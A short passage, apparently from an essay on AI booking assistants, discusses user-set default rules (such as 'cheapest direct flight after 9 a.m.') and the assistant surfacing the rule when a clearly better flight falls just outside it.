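*Letting users set the defaults* has the least direct evidence, but it fits what Jachimowicz and colleagues found about implied advice. If the woman wrote the rule "book the cheapest direct flight after 9 a.m." herself, she won't mistake it for the assistant's opinion. She may still keep it out of habit after it stops suiting her. The assistant could show her the rule whenever a flight just outside it is much better, such as one at 8:50 for half the price.
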